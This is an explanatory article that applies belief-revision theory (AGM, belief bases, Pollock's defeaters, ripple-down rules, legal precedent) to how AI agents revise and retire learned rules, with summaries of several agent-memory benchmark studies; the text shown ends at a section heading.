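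When the agent learns that tomorrow's change did not pass, it first contracts by "it passed" and then adds "it did not pass". Superseding a rule takes the same two steps, but AGM does not record which belief replaced which.

The contraction is the hard step. A and B together imply C, so deleting C alone achieves nothing, and the agent must give up A or B as well. AGM requires it to give up as little as possible. The candidates are the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply C, which logicians call remainders. A selection function $\gamma$ picks the best of them, and the agent keeps only what the chosen remainders have in common:

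$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp p)$$

Here $K \perp p$ is the set of all remainders. If $\gamma$ picks a single remainder, the agent might keep the rule and conclude that the change must have touched code. If it picks one that contains A but not B and another that contains B but not A, the agent loses both beliefs. This construction, partial meet contraction, was the main innovation of the 1985 paper.

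The logic does not determine which remainders are best. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. On this view, laws of nature should usually survive a conflict with single facts because they explain more. That is poor advice for a rule an agent wrote after two builds. If the rule conflicts with a single fact, such as the list of files in tomorrow's change, the rule is more likely to be wrong because the agent can read the list directly.

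Almeida and Casals (2026) write in *From Doyle to AGM* that so little practical software implements AGM partly because the theory requires a ranking of beliefs but offers little guidance on how to obtain one from users or data. Revision is also co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. They argue that builders may still learn from the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose designers had to worry about speed.

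AGM revision also assumes that the agent has learned something new about a world that stayed the same. That fits the API reference, where the rule had always been too broad, but not the dead-link check, where the rule was right until the team changed the build. Logicians call the second case *updating* and treat it separately. One approach attaches a time to each belief, so that "documentation changes passed in March" stays true after the rule stops working in April. EvoBelief does something similar when it opens a new period of evidence.

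### The dispute over recovery

Partial meet contraction satisfies six basic conditions, or postulates. Five of them are fairly uncontroversial. For example, contraction must remove the statement (unless it is a logical truth), must not add anything, and must change nothing if the agent did not hold the belief in the first place. The disputed postulate is *recovery*:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

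Recovery requires that if an agent gives up $p$ and later accepts it again, all its original beliefs return. This requirement is meant to prevent the unnecessary loss of beliefs, and sometimes it seems right. For example, someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, seems to end up with the beliefs she started with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where recovery seems wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra had a child. Under recovery, she must then believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for that was the novel.

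The trouble comes from logical closure. The reader believed that Cleopatra had a son, so her belief set also contained the consequence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". In general, if $K$ contains $q$, it also contains $p \rightarrow q$, and every remainder keeps that conditional. If a remainder left it out, adding it back would make the remainder imply $p$, since remainders are as large as they can be without implying $p$. The remainder would then already imply $(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow p$, which is logically equivalent to $p$, contradicting the definition of a remainder. The conditional therefore survives contraction, and when $p$ is added back, $q$ follows again.

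Hansson (1991), in *Belief contraction without recovery*, tried to replace the disputed recovery postulate with *core-retainment*, a condition that looks much weaker. It allows contraction to remove a belief only if that belief helped make $K$ imply $p$. But he found that for logically closed belief sets, core-retainment and four of the other postulates together imply recovery.

Other attempts to avoid recovery also have drawbacks. Under *severe withdrawal*, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied, any two beliefs that are not logical truths are linked so that giving up a particular one of them, and sometimes either one, means giving up the other. A scholar who stops believing that her car is outside the house might also have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, or the other way round.

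### Why a store of rules is a belief base

Hansson solved this by dropping logical closure. A *belief base* is a set of statements that the agent holds in their own right. Their consequences count as beliefs only while the base supports them. The reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". When the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had children, she must give up both statements. She also loses the conditional, because it was never in the base. If she later accepts that Cleopatra had a child, she does not regain her belief in a son or a daughter.

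An agent's file of lessons is much more like a base than a closed theory, because it is a finite list of separate entries and most of what follows from them is not written down. The file can also contain a contradiction and still be useful. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so there is only one inconsistent closed theory, which contains every statement in the language. But inconsistent bases can differ from one another, and an agent can repair one by removing the entries it needs least.

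The wording of an entry in a base affects what happens to it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people who hold the same political beliefs for different reasons. Similarly, two agents on the documentation project can store different entries from which the same conclusions follow. One stores "the project uses the old build tool" and "documentation changes pass". The other stores "the project uses the old build tool" and "if the project uses the old build tool, documentation changes pass". When the team switches tools, each agent replaces the entry about the tool. The first still expects documentation changes to pass, but the second no longer has a view on whether they will.

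Narrowing a rule also works differently in a base. Suppose an agent's base holds only the broad rule, and the agent learns that the rule fails for generated pages. When it removes the rule, it also loses the weaker claim that changes to hand-written pages pass, because that claim was only a consequence of the rule. In a closed belief set, the weaker claim is itself a belief and can survive the contraction. An agent with a base has to add the narrower rule as a new entry, which is one reason systems like EvoBelief need an explicit step for narrowing.

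To prevent needless losses from a base, logicians use a postulate called *relevance*. If contracting the base $A$ by $p$ removes an entry $q$, there must be a set $A'$ such that

$$A \div p \subseteq A' \subseteq A, \quad p \notin Cn(A'), \quad p \in Cn(A' \cup \{q\})$$

The agent may drop an entry $q$ only if some set $A'$ does not imply $p$ but would imply it with $q$ added. $A'$ must contain everything the agent kept and may include some of what it dropped. So an agent that gives up the documentation rule may not also discard an unrelated note about the user's preferred date format. Core-retainment is the same condition, except that $A'$ need not contain everything the agent kept.

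Recent papers on agent memory have confused the history of these two postulates. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents relevance and core-retainment as guarantees of the AGM framework and cites the 1985 paper for them. But the 1985 paper used recovery as its condition against needless loss of beliefs. Hansson introduced core-retainment in 1991 to replace recovery, and *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) credits him with the postulates, including relevance, that characterise partial meet contraction on belief bases.

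The misattribution matters because the 1985 paper assumes a logically closed theory, and on such a theory core-retainment implies recovery. A system that keeps a list of separate rules needs the version for bases. Its designers also have to show that its method of removing rules satisfies the postulates. In the system that Cui and colleagues built, a language model reads the evidence and decides which rules to deactivate, and the logic does not guarantee that it will choose well.

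Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, credits Hansson and works with belief bases. The paper describes Kumiho, a memory system that Park's company offers as a cloud service and that never overwrites an entry. If an agent narrowed the documentation rule, Kumiho would store the new wording as a second revision, link it to the first with an edge labelled "Supersedes", and move a tag called "current" to the new revision. The old revision would stay in the store, but the agent would see it only on explicit request. Another kind of edge, "Depends_On", records which conclusions rest on which entries. When an entry changes, the software can follow these edges to list the conclusions that may need review, much as a truth maintenance system would, but it does not decide which still hold.

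Park offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies the basic AGM postulates for revision, along with relevance and core-retainment, and rejects recovery. Whether it satisfies two supplementary postulates remains open. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated test scenarios, which is evidence that the software follows the postulates but not that agents using it hold better beliefs. The proofs cover a deliberately simple logic in which each basic statement links particular things, as in "the client prefers warm colours". A rule about all documentation changes cannot be written in that form, so something outside the logic, such as a language model, has to detect that a failed build contradicts the rule.

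### Two kinds of challenge

In standard AGM revision, the agent always accepts new information and removes any beliefs that conflict with it, so a reviewer has no way to only raise a doubt. Later logicians defined *semi-revision*, in which the agent weighs a new statement against its existing beliefs and may reject it. Makinson proposed a variant in which the agent rejects anything that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs.

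Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning its conclusions are reasonable until some further fact defeats them. In *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987), the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think the evidence does not support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, and then the observer learns that red lights are shining on it. The object may well be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

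A documentation change that breaks the build rebuts the claim that all such changes pass. Suppose instead a reviewer discovers that the build server had been skipping the documentation folder. No documentation change has failed, but the passing builds no longer count as evidence. The agent should go back to having no opinion rather than conclude that documentation changes break the build.

The two kinds of challenge require different responses. A rebutting defeater usually means that the rule covers too much, so the agent has to narrow it or give it up. After an undercutting defeater, the rule's scope may still be correct, and the agent should demote the rule instead, because it might be reinstated under a build that does check documentation. If the agent treated an undercutting defeater as a counterexample, it would look for an exception that does not exist.

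Defeaters can have defeaters too. If it turns out that the reviewer read the logs of a different project, the passing builds support the rule again. A truth maintenance system can represent this by letting a passing build support the rule only while "the server skips documentation" is out. Counterexamples can be undercut in the same way. If the build failed because the server ran out of disk space and crashed, the failure no longer counts against the rule, and EvoBelief would record the result as inconclusive.

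### Adding an exception where a rule misfired

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed a practical way to narrow rules while working on medical expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hundreds of rules written by people. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), they observed that experts rarely explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, experts justify it in a way that depends on the case and on which other conclusions seem possible. An expert's rule may therefore be right in that context but wrong outside it, and changing the rule to handle a new case could make it give wrong results for old ones.

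Their solution, *ripple-down rules*, leaves the old rule as it is. When it gives a wrong answer, the expert attaches an exception at that exact point, and the program considers the exception only when the rule above it applies. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule, known as its cornerstone case. To add an exception, the expert has to name a feature that distinguishes the new case from the stored one. The documentation rule might grow like this:

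- If a change touches only documentation, the build passes. *Cornerstone case: the installation guide.*
  - Except if it edits a generated page by hand, the build fails. *Cornerstone case: the API reference.*
    - Except if the generator runs again before the build, the build passes. *Cornerstone case: the list of commands.*

The exception for generated pages cannot change the answer for the installation guide, because the expert had to base the exception on a feature that the guide lacks. Anyone who wonders why the exception exists can look up the API reference case and see what happened. An agent that instead rewrites its rule as "most documentation changes pass" loses both where the exception applies and the reason for it.

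The method has weaknesses too. The structure depends on the order in which cases arrive, and the expert may have to enter the same exception under several rules. An exception written after a single case may be too broad or too narrow. Because the method corrects mistakes by adding exceptions, it has no natural way to retire a rule. If the team replaces the whole build, a long chain of exceptions may remain under a rule that no longer describes anything.

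### Distinguishing and overruling

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, have a similar practice. A court's decision in one case creates a precedent, a rule that later courts must follow in similar cases. A later court can *distinguish* its case by pointing to a relevant difference, and then does not have to apply the earlier rule. A court with enough authority can also *overrule* the precedent, replacing the rule. Lower courts may distinguish the decisions of higher courts but may not overrule them.

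If any difference between cases were enough to narrow a rule, precedents would not bind anyone. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out two requirements. The modified rule must be the original rule with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the original case. Suppose the rule "documentation changes pass" came from a change to a hand-written installation guide. Narrowing it to "changes to hand-written documentation pages pass" meets both requirements, but narrowing it to "changes to the FAQ page pass" fails the second because the rule would no longer cover the original case. EvoBelief similarly checks whether a narrowed rule still has enough of its old evidence.

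John Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) turns these limits into a formal test. Each case has features that favour one side or the other. When a court decides for one side, it gives its reason priority over the features that favoured the other side. Later courts may decide as they like, provided that the priorities they set do not contradict the earlier ones.

Suppose a team must decide whether a change needs a trial build. The first change touches only documentation, which speaks against a trial build, but it is long, which speaks in favour of one. The team skips the trial build because the change is only documentation. This sets the priority

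$$\{\text{long}\} < \{\text{only documentation}\}$$

The next change is also long and contains only documentation, but it edits a generated page. The team may order a trial build because the page is generated, since no earlier decision considered that. It cannot order one just because the change is long, since that would reverse the priority it has already set. Horty shows that courts that keep their priorities consistent in this way are about as free as they would be under limits like Raz's.

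How broad to make a rule initially is a separate question. *A Theory of Rule Development* (2014), by the economists Glenn Ellison and Richard Holden, models a principal who guides an agent by issuing rules as situations arise. A broad rule settles more future cases but also gets more of them wrong, and these errors matter most when the rule is hard to change later.

Learned rules are only partly like precedents. A precedent records a decision by someone with authority, and a court may have to follow it even if it thinks the decision was mistaken. An agent's learned rule is a prediction based on what happened, such as a build result, so the agent has no reason to keep believing it once it has proved false and can stop without anyone's approval. Raz's conditions can help an agent avoid narrowing a rule carelessly, but they apply more directly to the decisions people have made about its work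 than to the rules it has learned.

### How a summary comes to bind

A learned rule begins as a summary of what happened in earlier cases. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls contrasted two views of rules. On the *summary view*, a rule reports how similar cases turned out when people judged each on its merits. The rule saves time, but the cases come before it, and anyone may ask whether it is correct or suits the case at hand. On the *practice view*, rules create the activity they govern. Without the rules of baseball, nobody could strike out, and a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood the game.

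"Documentation changes do not break the build" is a summary rule. If an agent can see that a particular change will fail, it has no reason to follow the rule and predict a pass. A permission to deploy is closer to a rule of practice, because it exists only within an arrangement between a principal and an agent.

A rule that begins as a summary may not remain one. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. A restaurant might ban dogs because they annoy customers, but the ban also covers guide dogs that would annoy nobody, and it misses other sources of annoyance. The ban is only a rule of thumb if the staff decide every case by its purpose. It becomes entrenched when they apply it even where it does not serve that purpose, treating the wording as a reason in itself. Schauer uses "entrenchment" differently from Gärdenfors, who uses it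 to rank beliefs by how reluctantly an agent should give them up.

An agent's memory can entrench a rule without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent writes "skip the trial build for documentation changes" after two passing builds, then retrieves that sentence a month later without any record of the builds. It cannot check whether a change to the API reference resembles the cases that justified the advice, so it has to rely almost entirely on the wording. Storing the evidence next to the rule makes it easier for the agent to treat the rule as a summary of past cases, provided that it reads the evidence.

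Schauer thought entrenchment was sometimes justified. Firm rules make behaviour predictable, and they can produce better results than case-by-case judgement when the person judging is hurried, biased or poorly informed. They could also produce better results for an agent that is good at inventing reasons why the present case is special. Its developers may want it to run a trial build every time, even when it is confident that the build will pass.

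### One failed build under each theory

The theories give different results for the same event. Suppose an agent holds the documentation rule, edits the API reference by hand, and the build fails. It concludes that the rule is at fault, and it knows that the page was generated. Its next task is to edit the tutorial, which is hand-written.

| Theory | What happens to the rule | What the agent expects for the tutorial |
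|---|---|---|
| Truth maintenance | The whole rule goes out | Nothing, unless another justification supports a pass |
| AGM with a closed belief set | The rule goes, but weaker claims that followed from it may stay | A pass, if the selection function keeps a weaker claim that covers the tutorial |
| Belief base | The rule goes, and so do claims that rested on it alone | Nothing, until the agent writes a narrower rule |
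| Pollock's defeaters | The rule fails as a universal claim but may remain as a default | A pass by default |
| Ripple-down rules | The wording stays, with an exception beneath it | A pass |
| Distinguishing a precedent | The rule gains a condition and still covers the earlier cases | A pass |

A truth maintenance system or a belief base can give the same answer as ripple-down rules if someone has already written the exception or the narrower rule. Otherwise, the agent loses a prediction that was probably right. Ripple-down rules and distinguishing keep the prediction, but they depend on the agent identifying the right difference. If the build failed because of a dead link, the tutorial may fail as well.

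The order changes if the agent later learns that the build server had crashed and the failure had nothing to do with the API reference. A truth maintenance system restores the rule automatically, because the reason for withdrawing it is gone. Pollock's account gives the same result. An agent with a belief base has to write the rule again or fetch it from an archive. Under ripple-down rules, the mistaken exception keeps predicting failures for generated pages until a change to one of them passes and someone adds an exception to it.

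The theories also differ over when the agent should follow a rule. Suppose its notes still contain "skip the trial build for documentation changes", and it sees that the next change edits a generated page by hand. On Rawls's summary view, it should run the trial build, because the past cases behind the advice were not like this one. If the advice has become entrenched in Schauer's sense, the agent skips the trial build, even though it has good reason to expect a failure.

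## Do agents do better when they revise their rules than when they only add to them?

An agent could keep every lesson it writes, without revising any, and leave the model to work out which ones apply at the next task. On the documentation project, its file would soon contain both "documentation changes pass" and "changes to the API reference fail", along with advice about a build the team has since replaced. The agent could instead delete each lesson that fails. The file would stay short, but if the team went back to the old build, the agent would have to learn its quirks again. Cui and colleagues call this tradeoff the retention–forgetting dilemma.

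### Retiring rules without deleting them

Cui and colleagues address this by storing each rule separately from the evidence about it. The agent makes a batch of about 16 predictions and learns the outcomes. A language model then plays three roles in turn. As the *critic*, it compares the agent's reasoning on the same case with and without the rules, and judges which rules helped and which did harm. As the *proposer*, it adds these judgements to each rule's evidence record and drafts new rules for errors that no existing rule covers. As the *curator*, it reads the records of all the rules together and withdraws rules with consistently bad results, which the paper calls deprecation. The text and evidence of withdrawn rules stay on file.

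The curator also writes what they call skills. These are instructions about which rules take priority, what to do when rules conflict, and when to follow none of them. After batch *k*, the last two roles produce

$$\Xi_k, P_k = \text{Proposer}(E_k, L_{k-1}, \Xi_{k-1})$$

$$L_k, S_k = \text{Curator}(L_{k-1}, S_{k-1}, \Xi_k, P_k)$$

where $E_k$ stands for the critic's judgements, $P_k$ for the proposed rules, $L_k$ for the rules, $S_k$ for the skills and $\Xi_k$ for the evidence. The evidence $\Xi$ only ever grows. During a task, the agent sees the skills and the active rules, but not the retired ones.

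Systems that edit a rule in place, such as *ExpeL*, lose part of this record. If an agent changes "documentation changes pass" to "changes to hand-written pages pass", the votes it had collected were for the old rule. It must then collect new votes or count the old ones toward a rule they weren't cast for. A permanent record also lets the proposer see why an earlier rule failed and avoid proposing the same rule in other words.

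Cui and colleagues tested the loop on share prices. The agent looked at a chart of the last 20 trading days for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google or Microsoft and predicted the direction of the price over the next five days. It learned from 2013–2016 data and was tested on 2017 data. The figures are averages over five runs.

| How the agent treats its rules | Correct direction | Average return per trade | Largest fall from a peak |
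|---|---|---|---|
| Has no learned rules | 51.2% | 0.16% | 34.5% |
| Adds rules and keeps them all | 46.3% | −0.08% | 35.2% |
| Scores rules and edits them in place | 51.1% | 0.14% | 24.4% |
| Uses the full loop | 56.5% | 0.33% | 13.0% |

The agent that only added rules was less accurate than the agent with no rules. The agent that edited its rules in place matched the one with no rules, and only the agent that used the full loop did better.

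These results do not show that retiring rules caused the difference, because the full loop also adds evidence records and skills. An agent that knows when to ignore its rules could avoid much of the harm without retiring any of them. Cui and colleagues did not run the loop without retirement or without the skills. They also did not compare archiving a failed rule with deleting it, so they did not test whether archiving helps when an old lesson matters again.

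The evidence is also weak because it comes from one market in one year. The five companies are all large American technology firms, and Cui and colleagues describe the period as mostly a rising market. Three of the curator's six skills concern recovery after a decline, which is good advice as long as prices keep recovering. The comparison doesn't include an agent that always predicts a rise. Repeating the test five times on the same year shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how the rules would have done in a falling market like that of 2008.

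Cui and colleagues cite *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of written procedures for agents, which gives some support for checking rules before trusting them. Curated procedures raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while procedures that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. But the agents received each procedure once and never revised it, so the result concerns the initial quality of rules, not the effect of revising them.

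### When the old rules are still true

Adding rules can go wrong even if none of them becomes outdated. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 series of counting tasks with hidden rules. Each series has four levels, and every level adds a rule while all the earlier ones stay in force. For example, an agent might learn that flights in "review queue B8" do not count, and that Lufthansa is in the queue. It then learns from practice that Thai Airways is also in the queue but ITA Airways is not. The hidden category is the founding members of Star Alliance, and the test includes members that the agent has not yet seen in the queue, such as United Airlines.

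With GPT-6-Luna, agents using three of the better methods for keeping lessons scored at most five points higher than an agent that never learned. They recorded Lufthansa and Thai Airways as special cases and correctly excluded only 6% to 12% of the members they had not seen. When practice revealed another member, they added it to the list but still missed the next one. An agent on the documentation project could do the same by recording that the API reference fails, then that the list of commands fails, without recording that generated pages fail when somebody edits them by hand. Each entry would correctly narrow the original rule, but the agent would still be wrong about the next generated page.

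The stronger GPT-6-Sol often found the category. The ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet methods reached about 78% accuracy with it, compared with about 53% with GPT-6-Luna. Each method updated its notes the same way with both models, so much of a method's apparent success or failure at keeping rules may be due to the ability of the model that writes them.

As the agents learned new rules, they also began to apply older ones too widely. With GPT-6-Sol, programs based on Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes correctly left alone 99.4% of the values outside the first rule's category at level one, but only 77.5% at level four. For ACE with GPT-6-Luna, the figure fell from 95.0% to 84.4% over the same levels. The agents had not forgotten the first rule, since both methods still applied it to members of the category about as often as before.

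This is a drawback of accumulating rules, but the benchmark cannot show that retiring rules would reduce it, because every rule remains correct to the end and an agent that retired one would score lower. It does show one danger of careless revision. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites all its notes at every update. In one variant, where the agent also received written advice on how to find the category, 69% of its notes no longer mentioned the label that the current rule was about, because the rule had been lost in rewriting.

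### Keeping the experience and discarding the rules

A more radical answer to the dilemma is to store no rules at all. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that an agent can relearn a wrong rule after someone deletes it, which they call error reproduction. Suppose an agent believes that it must clear the build cache before every documentation change. It follows this rule and the builds pass, so every successful log now begins with a cleared cache. If somebody then deletes the rule, the agent sees the pattern the next time it looks through its logs for lessons and writes the rule again.

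Wang and colleagues have only suggestive evidence that faulty rules lead agents to write more faulty rules. They marked a stored rule as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more often suspect if the agent had written them from tasks in which a suspect rule was present. They do not claim to have shown a cause, and hard tasks could also explain the result, since they lead to both more failures and worse lessons.

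Their design, Anti-Persistence, keeps the full record of each task and its outcome. When a new task arrives, the software finds similar past tasks and does one of four things with them. It shows the records to the agent as they are, or it has a model turn them into patterns to imitate, an overall strategy, or warnings drawn from failures. The agent uses this guidance for one task, and the software then discards it. To choose among the four modes, the software normally picks the mode $\mu$ with the highest value of

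$$\hat{r}(\mu \mid \tau) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\max(n_\mu, 1)}}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the mode's average result on past tasks similar to the current task $\tau$, minus a small penalty if the mode needed an extra call to the model. $N$ is the number of similar tasks found, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used that mode, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours modes the agent has rarely tried.

Wang and colleagues compared this with other kinds of memory on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop), using three models. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and environment.

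| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Task records together with rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Task records only | 53.5% |
| Task records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Stored rules beat no memory in all nine combinations, so the title overstates the case against them. But plain records did better than rules in seven of the nine, and adding rules to the records lowered the average. In a more direct test, the agent wrote guidance in the same way but either kept it or discarded it. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With the more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, 96.0% against 92.7%.

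The study also included a system that prunes its rules, Wang and colleagues' adaptation of AutoRefine. Every second round, it deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the rules that the agent has used at least three times. It did worse than the plain store of rules in six of the nine combinations and better in two. AutoRefine also finds and writes rules differently, so pruning may not be the reason. But its scoring is crude. A rule's score depends on how often the agent succeeded at tasks in which the rule came up, so a useful rule that mostly comes up in hard tasks gets a low score. The critic in the share-price study avoids this by checking how the agent reasons about the same case without the rule.

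None of the three benchmarks changes its rules partway through, so although the results show that agents often write bad rules, they provide little evidence about good rules that go out of date. Anti-Persistence has no particular protection against outdated rules. It gives recent results more weight when choosing a mode, but not when choosing which task records to use. If the team adds a check for dead links, the old passing builds stay in the store, and the agent can keep deriving the old rule from them. *Experience Rot* found that outdated experience can leave an agent worse off than no experience.

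### What happens when a rule stops being true

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in a simulated market for five episodes. In one set of tests, the first three episodes followed one pattern and the last two followed the opposite pattern. Before and after each of the last two episodes, the researchers froze a copy of the agent's memory and tested it on a separate episode that followed the new pattern.

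Three of the methods differ mainly in how easily a lesson becomes a rule. Reflection stores each lesson as a separate record and never revises it. Single-Evidence Memory creates or replaces a rule after one episode. Consolidated Memory does so only after two episodes suggest the same thing, although it can drop a rule sooner if the model marks it invalid. The scores compare each method's trading returns, after penalties for breaking limits, with those of an agent that stores nothing.

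| Method | Score on new tasks of a familiar kind | Change after one contrary episode | Change after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.169 | −0.243 | −0.331 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.460 | 0.471 | 0.716 |
| Consolidated Memory | −0.036 | −0.031 | −0.180 |

These results are what one would expect if revision helped. The method that replaces rules most readily improved after the change and the method that only adds lessons got worse, while the order was reversed when the pattern stayed the same. But none of the effects in the last two columns was statistically significant for any method after Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Single-Evidence Memory also started low, scoring 0.628 below the agent without memory on the new pattern just before the contrary episodes, and it ended only 0.088 above that agent. Consolidated Memory had little chance to adapt, since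 two contrary episodes are the fewest that could satisfy its threshold.

The learned rules in these three methods influenced the agent through its prompt but did not override the trading limits in the standard risk protocol. An agent could learn that larger positions had been profitable and propose one, but this did not raise its position limit.

### When revision itself goes wrong

Revising rules helps an agent only if it changes the right ones. In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this with an agent that searched for relevant Chinese court cases. The agent wrote rules for rewording search queries, such as adding synonyms for legal terms. It then tested combinations of these rules and removed rules that seemed useless. To guard against hasty removal, the software asked the model seven times whether any rule should be removed. If most answers were yes, it asked seven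 times which one, and removed a rule only if most answers agreed.

The agent had instructions to keep not many more than six rules. With the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it ended up with 37.8 on average. It had 500 steps to explore combinations of rules, of which there are 63 with six rules and about 275 billion with 38. With gpt-oss-120b, it kept 5.8 rules, but it sometimes discarded an effective rule without testing it enough, and a few of the discarded rules were nearly as good as the best it kept. Tao and colleagues think the larger model was mainly influenced by the instruction about the number of rules, and the smaller one by the warning against removing promising rules.

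Repeated voting helps when a model's answers vary by chance, but it does little about a consistent bias toward short lists, because the bias affects all seven votes in the same way. A mistaken removal is also hard to undo in this system, because the agent cannot test a removed rule again and must not write new rules that resemble it.

Despite these errors, the agent using gpt-oss-120b found slightly more of the relevant cases, an average of 61.55% compared with 60.94% for a simpler method that tested each rule separately and kept the best three. The rules it wrote late were no better than the early ones, so the gain probably came from selecting and combining rules. Tao and colleagues did not test a version that kept every rule, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from removing rules.

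Checking a revision against old cases can cause the opposite mistake. SkillBoost, a method by some of the same researchers as the trading benchmark, accepts a new set of instructions only if it raises the average score and makes fewer than a quarter of the test cases worse. Lin and colleagues describe an update after the market pattern had changed, in which one candidate scored 12.1 points higher on the new task but averaged 2.9 points lower on the earlier tasks. SkillBoost rejected it because it did worse on one of those earlier tasks. They all came from before the change, so the method was protecting the agent's performance under a market pattern that no longer held.

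The documentation project could run into the same problem. Suppose the FAQ page's build passed even though the page had a dead link. After the team adds the link check, the rule "pages with dead links fail" is correct, but it gives the wrong answer for that old build. Ripple-down rules would preserve the old answer too, because the expert has to leave it unchanged. An agent needs to know which of its old cases still describe the current build before it uses them to test a revision.

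In a separate experiment by Lin and colleagues, stricter checks made an agent safer mainly by making it change less, without improving its judgement. They compared an agent that accepted changes freely with one that had to show an improvement and limit its losses on earlier tasks. The stricter agent accepted harmful changes half as often (6.2% against 12.4%), but it missed improvements 16.5% of the time, while the freer agent missed none. In both versions, the checks agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

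### Should learned rules last at all?

Both sides of this argument assume that experience from one task helps with another. In *MC-EvoBench*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in Minecraft. They let an agent practise, then reset the world and emptied its inventory, so that only its stored experience carried over. They compared related experience with unrelated experience, related experience in shuffled order, and no experience. Related experience brought no reliable gain. It did not help with either of the two tasks involving tools, and a small gain in a task about types of wood depended on just one of the five runs.

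This result may reflect the agents' limits more than the value of memory. Even the best agent in the benchmark's main tests completed only 8.4% of the planned stages, and many attempts ended while the agent was still collecting wood, before a lesson about tools could have mattered. Still, most studies of learned rules leave out the comparison with unrelated experience. Without it, researchers can credit a rule with an improvement that any extra text in the prompt would have produced.

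The case against lasting rules is strongest for weaker models. With GPT-6-Luna, an agent that reread its raw practice history correctly excluded 20% of the unseen members, more than ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet or GEPA did with their notes. In the Anti-Persistence experiments, keeping its guidance hurt Llama-4-Scout far more than it hurt Qwen3-Coder-Next. A model that draws poor conclusions does better if it draws them again for each task, because each mistake then directly affects only one task.

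With GPT-6-Sol, the order changed. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet reached about 78% accuracy, while the agent that reread its history reached 70.3%. Wang and colleagues also gave an agent 30 tasks in AppWorld. It succeeded in 23% of them without rules, 40% with rules known to be correct and 20% with rules known to be wrong. On WebShop, having another model check each rule before storing it raised a rule-based agent's success from 38.7% to 46.0%. That was still below the 56.0% reached by Anti-Persistence, which uses guidance written for the task, and adding the checked rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success to 44.0%.

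Stored rules are also easier for a reviewer to correct, which success rates don't measure. If an agent works out new guidance for each task and then discards it, a reviewer who knows that the API reference is a generated page has no rule to correct. The reviewer could attach a note to the old build logs, but the agent would have to retrieve the note and interpret it correctly every time. With a stored rule, the reviewer can change the scope once and check the new wording. This only helps if somebody maintains the rules. In the share-price test, the agent that kept every rule stored them as readable text, and it still did worse than the agent with no rules.

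Both designs keep the evidence permanently, but they differ on how long to keep a conclusion drawn from it. That could vary by rule. After one passing build, an agent loses little by storing only the log and working out what it implies when the next documentation change arrives. Once builds of many different pages have passed, the agent has more reason to store the rule, as long as it can still check the logs when a build fails. Wang and colleagues suggest studying when outside verification would justify keeping a rule. EvoBelief's commitment condition is one possible test, although it made little difference in MiniGrid.

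## Does a revoked rule stop affecting what the agent does?

When a reviewer revokes a stored rule, its text usually stays in the store. The software that searches the store may still return that text to the agent.

Keeping the old wording lets a team restore the rule later and lets the agent explain its past decisions. Suppose the documentation team retired the rule "documentation changes pass the build" in April, when it added the check for dead links. In June, a developer asks why the agent skipped a trial build in March. The agent can answer only if it still has the rule and the dates the rule was in use.

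Systems that overwrite old records lose the history of what changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, asked 100 questions about facts that had since changed. When a language model rewrote outdated memories in place, the agent answered 42% of the questions correctly. When the system kept the old memories and marked them as superseded, the agent answered all of them correctly.

Soft revocation marks a record as revoked but keeps it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends using revoked records only for audits and reasoning about the past. To enforce that limit, some part of the system has to check for the mark and exclude the record before the agent plans its next task.

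### Three ways a revocation can fail

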